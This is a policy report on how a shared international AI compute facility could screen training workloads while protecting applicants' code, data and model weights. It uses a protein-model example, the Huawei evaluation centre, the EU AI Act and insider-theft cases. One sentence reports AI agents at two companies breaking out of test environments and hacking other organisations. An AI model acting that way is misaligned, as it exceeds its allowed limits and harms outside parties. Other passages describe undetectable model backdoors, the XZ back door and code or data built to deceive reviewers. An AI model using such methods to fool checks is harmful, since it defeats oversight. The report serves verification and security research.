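# Protecting applicants' code, data and model weights during workload screening at a shared AI compute facility

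## What does screening ask applicants to show, and who might steal it?

Workload screening means checking a computing job, before or while it runs, to find out whether it is of a permitted kind. The idea comes from proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence, under which states would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train AI models. In return, they would offer access to a shared international compute centre (the facility), which would accept only work on an agreed list. A firm, laboratory or state body (the applicant) would ask to run a workload there. A workload is a computing job together with its code, data, settings and any model it starts from or produces. A reviewer would decide whether the workload is permitted, and an operator would run the machines, which would be located in a host state.

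A reviewer at a shared AI compute facility has to learn what an applicant's job is, and much of the material that would show this is also what a competitor would pay for. No such facility exists, so evidence about protecting applicants comes from draft agreements, inspectorates that already handle other people's secrets, and security research on existing chips.

### The proposals that come nearest

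*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that is the closest thing to a blueprint. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the most advanced AI development. The draft measures training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and would be monitored, while smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring. The paper estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was already public, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about four times the limit.

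The same draft agreement would require AI chips to be moved into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips elsewhere (16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025). Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips inside the facilities. Scher and colleagues suggest offering states access to AI infrastructure for allowed uses as one inducement to join, which is an early version of the idea of a pooled facility. They list the risk that verification leaks sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

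*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which only the one by Scher and colleagues would consolidate chips in monitored facilities. Four of the eight would have an authority approve training in advance, which is the step most like screening. Seven would place inspectors on site. Three would have someone rerun declared workloads as a check, which requires the code and data to remain available somewhere after the developer has finished with them. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave aside commercial and sovereignty frictions, including an applicant's fear of theft.

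*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND and several partners, gives the fullest treatment of confidentiality. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, above all models, data and code, from unauthorized access and especially from theft. They think states could eventually check compliance without giving up that protection, though many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". The paper covers uses of thousands of chips for months at a time. A facility open to ordinary applicants would probably see many smaller jobs, so the conclusions apply only in part.

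### A biotechnology firm applies

A hypothetical biotechnology firm asks the facility for 512 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI training runs) for ten days. It wants to start from an open-weight model, whose learned numbers anyone may download, and train it further on the firm's own protein data. The model has 70 billion of these numbers, called parameters. The data contain 20 billion tokens, the units of training material, which here are short stretches of protein sequence.

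A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^9) = 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP

That is just under the 10^22 line, so the run would need no approval under Scher and colleagues' thresholds. But the chip request does not fit that figure. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format most training uses, and 40% of that is a fair guess for a well-run job. At that rate, 512 of them would finish the declared training in about eleven and a half hours. In ten days they could perform roughly 1.8 × 10^23 operations, about twenty times the declared amount and well within the band that needs approval.

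The firm may have good reasons for the margin, such as trial runs to find the right settings, several passes over the same data, testing, and slack for crashes. It may also want the other nine days for something it has not mentioned. The reviewer cannot tell from the request and has to ask for more information. The firm could not avoid the question by buying its own chips, since 512 H100s are 32 times what the draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

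The facility must also decide whether its cap covers the computing already spent on training the open model. If it does, any 70-billion-parameter model trained on more than about 2.4 trillion tokens would have passed 10^24 FLOP before the biotechnology firm started work on it. A facility that wants to admit jobs like this one needs a rule for further training, and the reviewer needs to confirm which model the firm actually started from.

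### What the reviewer needs, and what it is worth to a thief

Baker and colleagues observe that much of the verification problem is the same whatever rule the parties adopt, because someone has to identify which models, data and code a developer used before tests can follow. One of their example rules would require testing how much a model widens access to weapons of mass destruction. That is the obvious worry with a protein model, and counting chips or FLOP doesn't address it. The reviewer needs some information about which proteins are in the data, what the finished model can do, or both.

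So the reviewer has a use for each of the four things that make up the workload.

| Item | What it is | In the example | Rough size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | The instructions that load the data, build the model and carry out the training | Public training software, plus the firm's own routine for turning proteins into tokens | A few megabytes |
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns | Protein sequences, some with the firm's laboratory measurements | 40–80 gigabytes |
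| Settings | The choices the firm makes before the run, such as how fast the model adjusts and in what mixture it sees the data | The outcome of earlier trial runs | A page or two of text |
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up the model | 70 billion numbers at the start, and 70 billion changed ones at the end | 140 gigabytes per copy |

The settings are the easiest to take, because a reviewer can memorize them or photograph them with a phone. They spare a rival the experiments needed to find out what works, which can be expensive for a large run. The value of the code is harder to judge. Most of it is probably public already, and the part worth stealing may be a few hundred lines that someone who has read them once could rewrite from the idea.

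The data are likely to be this firm's most valuable item. If they came from laboratory work, a competitor's only alternative to stealing them would be to repeat that work. The competitor could also use them to train a different model. Copying leaves the original in place, so the firm may never notice the theft.

A thief gains nothing by copying the weights the run starts with, because anyone can download them. But someone who copies the weights at the end of the run can use the trained model without the code, the data or the firm's permission. They may also be able to recover some of the data, since trained models can sometimes reproduce pieces of what they learned from. A 140-gigabyte copy fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about two minutes to send over a fast network link (10 gigabits a second).

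This ranking is a judgement and would change with the applicant. A leading AI company training an unreleased model would rank the finished weights far above everything else. A university group using public data might care only about being the first to publish. A facility that protects one item well and the others poorly will therefore suit some applicants and drive others away.

### Where the material lies open

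Even a short declaration in the application (the applicant's own statement of what the workload is and does) reveals, for example, that a firm is training on proteins, at what scale, from which base model and roughly when it expects results. A competitor could use these details in its own planning. The declaration will also be stored in email, shared folders and meeting notes, which are usually much less secure than a machine hall.

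During the check before the run, exposure depends on how much the reviewer reads. If the reviewer reads everything, the code, samples of the data and the settings are readable by people for as long as the review takes, which could well be longer than ten days. Hard cases also require more readers. A reviewer who does not know whether a set of proteins is dangerous has to show them to a specialist.

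During the run, the code, data and weights must be in the chips' memory, and the operator's administrators can read them there unless the chips have special protective features. Training jobs also save their state periodically so that a crash does not destroy days of work. For a model of this size, each save is about a terabyte because it includes the training algorithm's internal state as well as the weights. Ten days of training can leave dozens of these copies on the facility's disks.

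Monitoring creates another way for applicants' information to leak. Among other methods, Baker and colleagues describe a network tap, which intercepts the data passing between AI chips so that someone can compare it with the declared use. A tap that captures enough data to reveal a false declaration also captures data worth stealing. Baker and colleagues recommend vetting and constraining such devices extensively, and warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information.

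The last step is removing the results. The firm takes its finished weights home and wants the facility to erase everything else, including backups and log files. But the reviewer may want to test the finished model before letting it leave, and if the reviewer relies on rerunning part of the declared workload later, someone must keep the code, data and starting weights until then.

### Staff and reviewers

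Reviewers and administrators could steal applicants' material without breaking in, because their work gives them access to it. Some will have worked at the few companies that understand large-scale training, or will hope to work there next. In an international body, many will also be citizens of countries whose governments have an interest in what they see. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate that people most often cite as a model, has had leaks.

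The best-documented insider theft at an AI firm was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded them to his own computer. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that link them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Department does not list model weights among the stolen secrets. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

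A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the trade-secret counts but threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and two years of supervised release, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

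Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling as describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still moved two thousand pages out of Google over eleven months, and Google has far more money for security than a new international body is likely to have. The outcome of the espionage counts also suggests that it would be hard to punish a reviewer for serving a home state, because a court may be able to establish that someone took the files but not for whom.

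A more recent case, at OpenAI, is still an accusation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a blog summary of the prosecutors' announcement, reports that around 30 September 2026 company staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors say that security cameras showed one of the company's engineers, who was not authorized to enter the room, near it on several dates. They also say that a bag the engineer left elsewhere in the building on 5 October held a similar device. Federal authorities arrested the engineer on 9 October. The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

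The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to a report by the Russian outlet Vesti that cites CNBC (Kolinichenko, 2026). *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the trial will open on 20 January 2027. A court has kept the engineer in custody after prosecutors pointed to "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Prosecutors were arguing for detention, and no court has found that the engineer acted for a government.

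The contents of the recordings are also only alleged so far. In a filing reported on 23 November, prosecutors said there were dozens of recorded meetings, many of them with possible trade secrets. The subjects included customers, AI safety and a briefing for a foreign government, according to Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), a Swedish summary of *New York Times* and Bloomberg reports. If the prosecutors are right, the material taken was spoken discussion. A facility would produce a lot of it, because the quickest way for a reviewer to clear up a puzzling application is to ask the applicant to come in and explain it.

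### The host state and competing users

The host state has means that no employee has. It controls the ground, the power supply and the network cables, it decides who gets a visa, and it may have laws that compel people on its territory to hand over files. If a national company operates the machines, the staff with the deepest access may be the host's own citizens. A state can also wait longer than an employee, whose time is limited to a career. It could keep encrypted copies for years in the hope of reading them later. The argument that the host might steal files rests on these means, since the Google and OpenAI prosecutions both concern employees and are not evidence of what a government would do with a compute centre full of other countries' models.

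Competing users have the least access inside the facility but perhaps the strongest motive to steal. Two applicants may share a building, storage or network equipment, and a flaw in the barriers between them could let one read the other's files. A rival can also hire someone who already knows the secrets. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over a claim of this kind about hardware designs. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) reports that Apple alleges OpenAI used former Apple employees, job interviews and suppliers to obtain protected information, and that one engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026 kept a company laptop. No court has tested these claims, but they show why an applicant would ask where reviewers may work after they leave.

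None of these three cases involves stolen model weights. Ding took documents, the OpenAI charge concerns conversations, and Apple's suit concerns confidential designs and supplier information. In a facility, the review office would hold most material of that kind, so an applicant who worries only about the machine hall should also worry about that office. The cases are weak evidence that weights are at less risk, because there are only three and a competent thief of weights might never end up in court.

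### Why it matters who reviews, who operates and who hosts

Customers of an ordinary rented data centre trust its operator. Applicants who do not want to trust the operator will ask for confidential computing, a set of chip features that hide code and data from the machine's operator during processing. How much this hinders the reviewer depends on how the facility divides its work.

Suppose that one international body both decides on applications and runs the machines. Anything that hides a workload from the operator then hides it from the reviewer as well. The body would approve the protein training based on the firm's documents, then watch 512 sealed GPUs draw power for ten days. It could not check for itself whether the training took eleven hours or all ten days, or whether the data were proteins. It could still switch everything off, which Koopmanschap and Barten count on as the last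 resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. But an operator that cannot see the workload has little information for deciding when to do so.

If the reviewer and the operator are different bodies, the reviewer can examine the code and data beforehand, and the applicant can then seal them so the operator can't read them. During the run, the reviewer only needs assurance that the machines are running what it examined and nothing more. Chips may be able to provide this with a signed statement of the software they have loaded. This arrangement doesn't prevent theft by the reviewer's staff, because the applicant has still shown them its data.

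The host state complicates both arrangements because it can overlap with either role. A national company under contract may formally be the operator, while its government can access whatever the company can. Host-country officials may be among the reviewers, and the host's own biotechnology firms may be applying for the same GPUs. Before applying, an applicant would want to know which of these bodies can see the protein data in readable form, at which stage, and whether any two of them answer to the same government.

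## What does a reviewer learn from reading the full code, and what can still be missed?

The simplest way to screen a workload is to have the applicant show all of it. In a full-code review, reviewers read the complete source code, usually under supervision, and the applicant also shows them the data, settings and weights if they ask. Every other method withholds something from the reviewer. How much this weakens the screening depends on what the reviewer would have learned from the withheld material, so full disclosure is the baseline for judging the other methods.

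The reviewer would learn a lot from reading the code for the biotechnology firm's protein model. The firm declared 20 billion training tokens but asked for about twenty times the computing that this needs. If the program handles 4 million tokens per step, which is normal for a model of this size, one pass over the data takes 5,000 steps. A settings file that specifies 100,000 steps would account for nearly all of the ten days. The reviewer could also see which base model the program loads, whether it starts a second job, whether it tries to connect to an outside network and what it saves at the end.

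### Closed rooms and named readers

Lawyers in US patent suits routinely arrange this kind of reading. When one software company accuses another of infringement, its experts need to read the other's code, and the court issues a protective order that sets the conditions. The model order of the federal court for Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, is typical. The owner puts the code on a computer with no network connection, in a secured room, often at its lawyers' office. The readers can search the code but may not copy it to any device, and the owner may watch to make sure they don't. They can ask for printouts of limited portions they need for court papers. Many orders also cap the number of printed pages and forbid readers to copy lines of code into their notes.

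The order also controls who may enter the room. Each side must name its outside experts in advance and give their work history, and the other side can object. Employees of a competitor are not eligible. Anyone who has read the code must stay out of patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends, and some orders also ban work on competing products. When the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit considered such bans in *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), it accepted that even honest people find it hard to keep what they have learned out of their later work.

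These orders sometimes fail. In Apple's patent suit against Samsung, Samsung's outside law firm did not fully black out the terms of Apple's licence with Nokia in an expert report, and Samsung employees who were not allowed to see the terms received them. The court made the firm pay about $2 million in costs. The leak was accidental and involved contract terms rather than code. An international facility would need its own body with the power to punish such breaches, as the court did here.

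Some software companies voluntarily let outsiders inspect their code. Microsoft has let governments inspect the source code of Windows and other products since 2003, and in 2014 it opened the first of several transparency centres where government specialists can do so. Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, opened a centre in Zurich in 2018, a year after the US government ordered its agencies to remove the company's products. Visitors can look through the code with Kaspersky's staff present. They can also build the program from source and compare the result with the version on sale.

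The owner risks little in such a centre, because it chooses the room, the machine and the guests, and a visitor who stays a few days can read only a small part of Windows. The benefit to the reader is also modest. The US Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024 even though the code was open to inspection. It was worried about the Russian government's influence over the company, and what the company could do through later updates and its access to customers' machines. Reading the current version of the code cannot settle those concerns. The centres are good evidence that firms will tolerate supervised reading when their access to a market depends on it, but much weaker evidence about what readers find, since visiting governments rarely publish their findings.

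### Huawei's code in Banbury

The fullest public record of people reading a distrusted supplier's code comes from the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. It was set up under an arrangement between Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and the British government, which wanted to know what was going into the country's phone networks. The centre's staff read Huawei's code full time for years.

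Huawei owned the centre and appears to have paid for it. The staff worked within an annual budget agreed with the company, while the government paid for a yearly audit of their independence, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. The board had supervised the work since 2014. Its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive. Other Huawei managers, government officials and telecoms companies also had seats. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the decision when members disagreed. The NCSC chose which products the centre would examine.

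The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) records that British security teams approved the building, and that Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all of the company's source code. Reviewers needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, which typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. One recruit failed the vetting and had to leave.

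In 2018 the centre had 38 staff, completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of the public encryption library OpenSSL, from four different releases, and 304 partial copies. A later version had only six full copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

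Some of the code was also misleading. Huawei's rules told programmers to use safe versions of certain functions that copy memory, but in places programmers had redefined the safe function's name so that it called the unsafe one. An auditor who saw the approved name could easily have missed this. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice". The NCSC did not think the defects came from Chinese state interference. Programmers who only wanted to get past an internal rule had still made the auditors' job exceptionally hard, and an applicant who set out to deceive a reviewer would presumably be harder to catch.

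The centre's most instructive difficulty was showing that it was reading the right code. Programmers write source code, and programs called compilers turn it into a binary, the machine instructions that the phone network's equipment runs. The centre read the source code in Banbury, but Huawei built the binaries in China. To show that Huawei's binaries came from the code it had read, the centre had to build the product itself and get an equivalent binary.

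The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) mostly could not confirm that the source code it reviewed matched the binaries in British networks. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and some of the tools were obsolete or produced different output from the same input. The centre could not recreate many of the build environments. By the 2018 report, the parties had managed a repeatable build for one piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator was able to install that version. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that it could not be confident the centre had examined the precise source code behind the binaries in use, and it could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

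Later reports were mixed. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* says the 2020 report described a vulnerability "of national significance" that was found in 2019 and fixed before anyone exploited it. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei fixed everything the centre reported and supplied eight product builds that the NCSC could easily link to their source. It promised the same for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board still saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of the software, and complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products, which is a risk when the inspected company owns the inspectorate. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the centre's work continued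 but that no report had come out since 2021.

A compute facility should find the build problem easier because it would control the machines. It could build the software from the reviewed source itself, or have the chips attest to what they have loaded. Most AI training code is in Python, which runs more or less directly from the source text. But that code relies on Nvidia's drivers and mathematical libraries. Nvidia distributes much of this software only as binaries, so neither the reviewer nor the applicant has read its source.

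For applicants, the Banbury record is fairly reassuring, since no leak of Huawei's code from the centre seems to have come to light. But a reviewer can learn the code's weaknesses without taking a copy. The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a blog post by a software researcher, raises the possibility that the centre's real purpose was to find flaws that GCHQ could use for spying. The post offers no evidence for this speculation beyond the high clearances. The worry is still reasonable, because a list of several hundred weaknesses in a company's products is useful to anyone who wants to break into them.

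### What is still missing after the last line

Even a reviewer who has the right code and understands it perfectly cannot tell from it what the biotechnology firm's model will be able to do. The training program adjusts 70 billion weights until the model predicts the training sequences well. The same code could train the model on harmless enzymes or on toxins.

The reviewer has to look at the data, but there is too much to read. At perhaps 200 tokens per protein, 20 billion tokens make 100 million proteins. If 10,000 of them are dangerous, a specialist who examines 1,000 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing even one dangerous protein. Software can compare the whole set with lists of known toxins, which is much better, but it will miss any toxin that isn't on a list.

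Weights are harder to review than code. The reviewer can check that the starting weights match the public copy, number for number, but the finished weights are new, and nobody can tell what 70 billion numbers do by reading them. Testing the model helps only with the questions testers think to ask. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some kinds of trained model can carry a hidden behaviour that no practical inspection would reveal.

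Files that look like data can also contain instructions. A common older format for saving AI models in Python allows commands that run as soon as someone loads the file. In 2024, an attacker who had become a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool on most Linux systems, hid a back door in files disguised as test data. Part of the script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public code repository. Anyone could read the code, but an engineer named Andres Freund discovered the back door only after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual.

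Even in principle, no checker can always predict whether a program would start a forbidden training run. If one existed, an applicant could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the prediction, which would make the prediction wrong. Alan Turing used this kind of argument in 1936, and in 1953 Henry Rice extended it to practically every question about what programs do.

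The theorem matters less for a facility than it may seem, because it is about arbitrary programs and a facility can refuse any code that its reviewers find too tangled to follow. An approved job also has a fixed end, so someone could in principle find out what it does by running it, though this would take as much compute as the job itself. The practical problem is an applicant who writes code or prepares data to deceive the reviewer. Baker and colleagues list two versions of this problem among the open research problems: checking deliberately obscured workload code, and detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

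### The European Commission's power to look inside

The closest existing law to a reviewer's right of access is the European Union's AI Act. Article 92, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the information it has already gathered is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if it is investigating risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission may then ask for access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which other software sends a model questions and gets answers.

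The detailed rules came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may extend to the model weights and the machines that host the model, and may include everything the provider's own employees can see. Although a patent order lets the owner watch, the Commission may tell the provider to switch off any logging of what its evaluators do. This prevents the company from learning which tests to prepare for, but it also removes the company's means of noticing that an evaluator has copied something.

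In exchange, the company gets promises of confidentiality. EU law binds European Commission staff to professional secrecy even after they leave, and the regulation extends that duty to outside experts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous twelve months and check the expert's security arrangements. The company can object. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets, but the regulation sets no waiting period before an expert may go to work for a competitor.

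If the Commission accuses a company of breaking the rules, that company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally also see the unredacted documents on the file, including those supplied by other firms. The Commission must know their names in advance. Any of them can take a job with the accused company or another firm in the same market within three years of the investigation, but they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the files.

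The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). So far it has mainly requested information, and by late August it had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Among other things, it asked how the companies protect their models from theft and what access they give to outside evaluators (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*).

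The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found these documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Formal cases could open in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In its first high-profile case, the Commission has started with written answers and has not yet used its power to demand source code or weights, so how well the confidentiality rules protect them is untested.

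Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. That exemption would not work for a shared facility, because most of what it would screen is research on unreleased models.

### Scarce readers with good memories

The main drawback of reading the full code is the expert time it takes. Three megabytes of code is about 75,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, a reasonable pace for careful review, one person would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to review a ten-day job. Most of the biotechnology firm's code is public, though, and a computer can confirm in seconds that those files match the published versions. If that leaves 2,000 lines, the reading takes about a day. A leading AI company that wrote most of its own training software would save much less time this way. AI systems can read faster than people,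 but the applicant then has to trust whoever controls the computers running those systems.

People who can do this work are hard to find. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain considers the planned numbers too low and recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. In Banbury, 38 cleared specialists completed about one product evaluation each per year. A facility that examined every application that thoroughly would soon have a longer queue than applicants would accept.

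A reviewer can save time and protect secrets by reading only part of a system. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), which discusses arms control for machines such as military drones, argues that states are unlikely to let inspectors see all the software. It proposes that inspectors examine only critical subsystems, such as weapons release, and assume that AI may control the rest. This makes sense for a drone, where an inspector can trace the orders that reach the weapon. It would work less well for a training job, because the reviewer's main concern is the finished model, which the code, data and starting weights all shape.

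The applicant bears the risk that readers will remember what they saw. A sealed room stops them from leaving with 80 gigabytes of protein data, but it gives much less protection to the firm's routine for turning proteins into tokens. If a reader rewrote that routine from memory at their next employer, the firm would have great trouble proving where the idea came from.

The ban on competing work is the only rule in the patent orders that directly addresses what reviewers remember. The people best able to judge training code are the ones AI companies most want to hire, and two years is a long time to keep an engineer out of a field that changes every few months. The facility would probably have to pay reviewers well to accept the ban, or use reviewers who know less. Even with the ban, a company whose advantage rests on one unpublished training method might prefer to describe it in general terms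 and withhold the code.

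## How far can a review go on a written summary alone?

A company in that position would prefer a summary review, in which the reviewer decides from the applicant's declaration and some supporting figures without reading the code, data or weights. Reading a few pages takes an hour or two instead of weeks, and a competitor could not build much from them. But without seeing the workload, the reviewer can only check whether the applicant's statements are consistent with each other and with what the operator can observe from outside.

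### Six things to declare

For the biotechnology firm's protein model, the declaration might contain these items.

| Item | The firm's answer | What it helps to settle | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Designing industrial enzymes | Whether the stated use is on the permitted list | Whether the firm has another use in mind |
| Model | An open model with 70 billion parameters, to train further | Whether the rules allow that starting model, and how much computing each token needs | Whether the firm will really load that model |
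| Data types and sources | Protein sequences from public databases and the firm's laboratory | Whether to consult a specialist | Which proteins are in the files |
| Number of tokens | 20 billion | How much computing the training needs | Whether the training will stop there |
| Chip-hours | 512 GPUs for 240 hours, or 122,880 in all | The most computing the job could do | What the chips will do in that time |
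| Intended outputs | Finished weights and test results | What the firm should be taking home | What the finished model can do |

The numbers are more useful to the reviewer than the descriptions because they are harder to falsify. A firm can lie about its purpose by changing a sentence, but if it lies about the number of tokens, it must also adjust the chip-hours, and the new figures must still look sensible to someone who knows the field.

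Applicants may want to give ranges instead of exact figures, since rivals may be interested in the size of a dataset. But a range can be too wide to show whether the training needs approval. If the firm declared "10 to 30 billion tokens", the training would need between 4.2 × 10^21 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues' draft requires approval above 10^22 FLOP, which falls inside that range.

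### Half a day's work in a ten-day request

The firm's own figures do not agree. It declared about half a day of training (8.4 × 10^21 FLOP) and asked for chips that could do about 21 times as much in ten days. The rule of six operations per parameter per token counts about two operations for making a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four for working out how to adjust the parameters. Both estimates are rough, but they are not wrong by a factor of 21. One pass over the data would fill the ten days only if the chips ran at less than 2% of their rated speed.

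The reviewer should ask how many times the program will go through the data, how many trial runs the firm plans, what speed the firm has reached with this model before, and what the chips will do after training ends. Honest answers could account for most of the gap. Suppose the firm plans four passes over the data, plus trial runs equal to two more. It has never used so many chips at once and expects only half the usual speed, so each pass takes 23 hours. With a day for testing and 20% extra for crashes, the total comes to about eight days.

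That explanation is innocent, but four passes need about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so the main run now needs approval under the draft. The declaration should have given the number of tokens the model would process, counting repeats, and a well-designed form would have a field for this.

The reviewer could also offer fewer chips. With 64 GPUs, one pass would take just under four days, and in ten days the firm could do at most 2.6 times the training it first declared. This limit works even if the firm is lying, because the operator can end the job when the hours run out. The firm could still use all of those hours for something it never mentioned.

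### A supercomputer in Saudi Arabia

The closest working case is at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. The GPU partition of its supercomputer, Shaheen III, has 2,800 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with an H100-type GPU, according to KAUST's user guide, *Shaheen III GPU*. Running together at 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, they would reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in just over ten days. KAUST took ownership of the GPUs in October 2025 under the conditions of a US export licence, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *KAUST Unveils ‘Shaheen III,’ the Most Powerful Supercomputer in Middle East*. The university therefore has to satisfy the US government about what its users do.

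KAUST has long granted computing time largely on the basis of paperwork. In its June 2025 form, *Production Project Proposal Shaheen III CPU*, applicants describe the research and list the name, licence and function of each program they will use. They also show how they calculated the computing time and give the employer and citizenship of everyone involved, but they don't have to submit their code or data. The form covers the part of the machine that uses ordinary processors, and the licence for the GPUs may well require more.

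KAUST asks applicants seven yes-or-no questions about export control, in what it calls a "fundamental research questionnaire". Two concern military, intelligence or weapons work. The other five concern restricted information and restrictions on people, such as nondisclosure agreements, a sponsor's proprietary information and limits on researchers' nationality. Applicants must explain any yes answer. The questionnaire also covers how they will publish their results. In effect, KAUST treats secrecy as a reason to look more closely, but most commercial applicants to an international facility would have secrets to keep.

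*Shaheen III Access* (Hadri, 2025), a set of slides from KAUST's supercomputing laboratory, describes a two-stage review. Computing staff first check that the programs are ready for the machine, relying on the applicant's documentation or on earlier use of the same code. Scientists in the field, at KAUST or elsewhere, then judge the research. An allocation committee considers the results monthly and makes the final recommendation. Applicants may name people who should not see the proposal, and KAUST promises to respect their wishes. A shared facility could copy this rule with almost no effort, although applicants can only exclude the rivals they know about.

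KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) sets further rules for the ordinary processors and a smaller cluster. It bans weapons, military and intelligence work, and staff check users against a US government list of restricted parties. On the ordinary processors, project leaders must report all their work at least every three months. The permitted fields there include bioscience and large-scale data analysis, so a protein project would fit easily. Whether the project broke the ban on biological weapons would depend on the proteins and how the firm used the model.

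Each user of the GPU partition can have up to 64 GPUs. Anyone who wants more must justify the request and show that the program uses the extra chips well. The biotechnology firm would therefore have had to explain its 512 GPUs at the start. Users log in through a virtual desktop, jobs in the default queue can run for at most 24 hours, and the 20 petabytes of working storage are encrypted, according to KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026). Encryption protects the files if someone steals a disk, but not from an operator who holds the keys, as operators of shared storage usually do.

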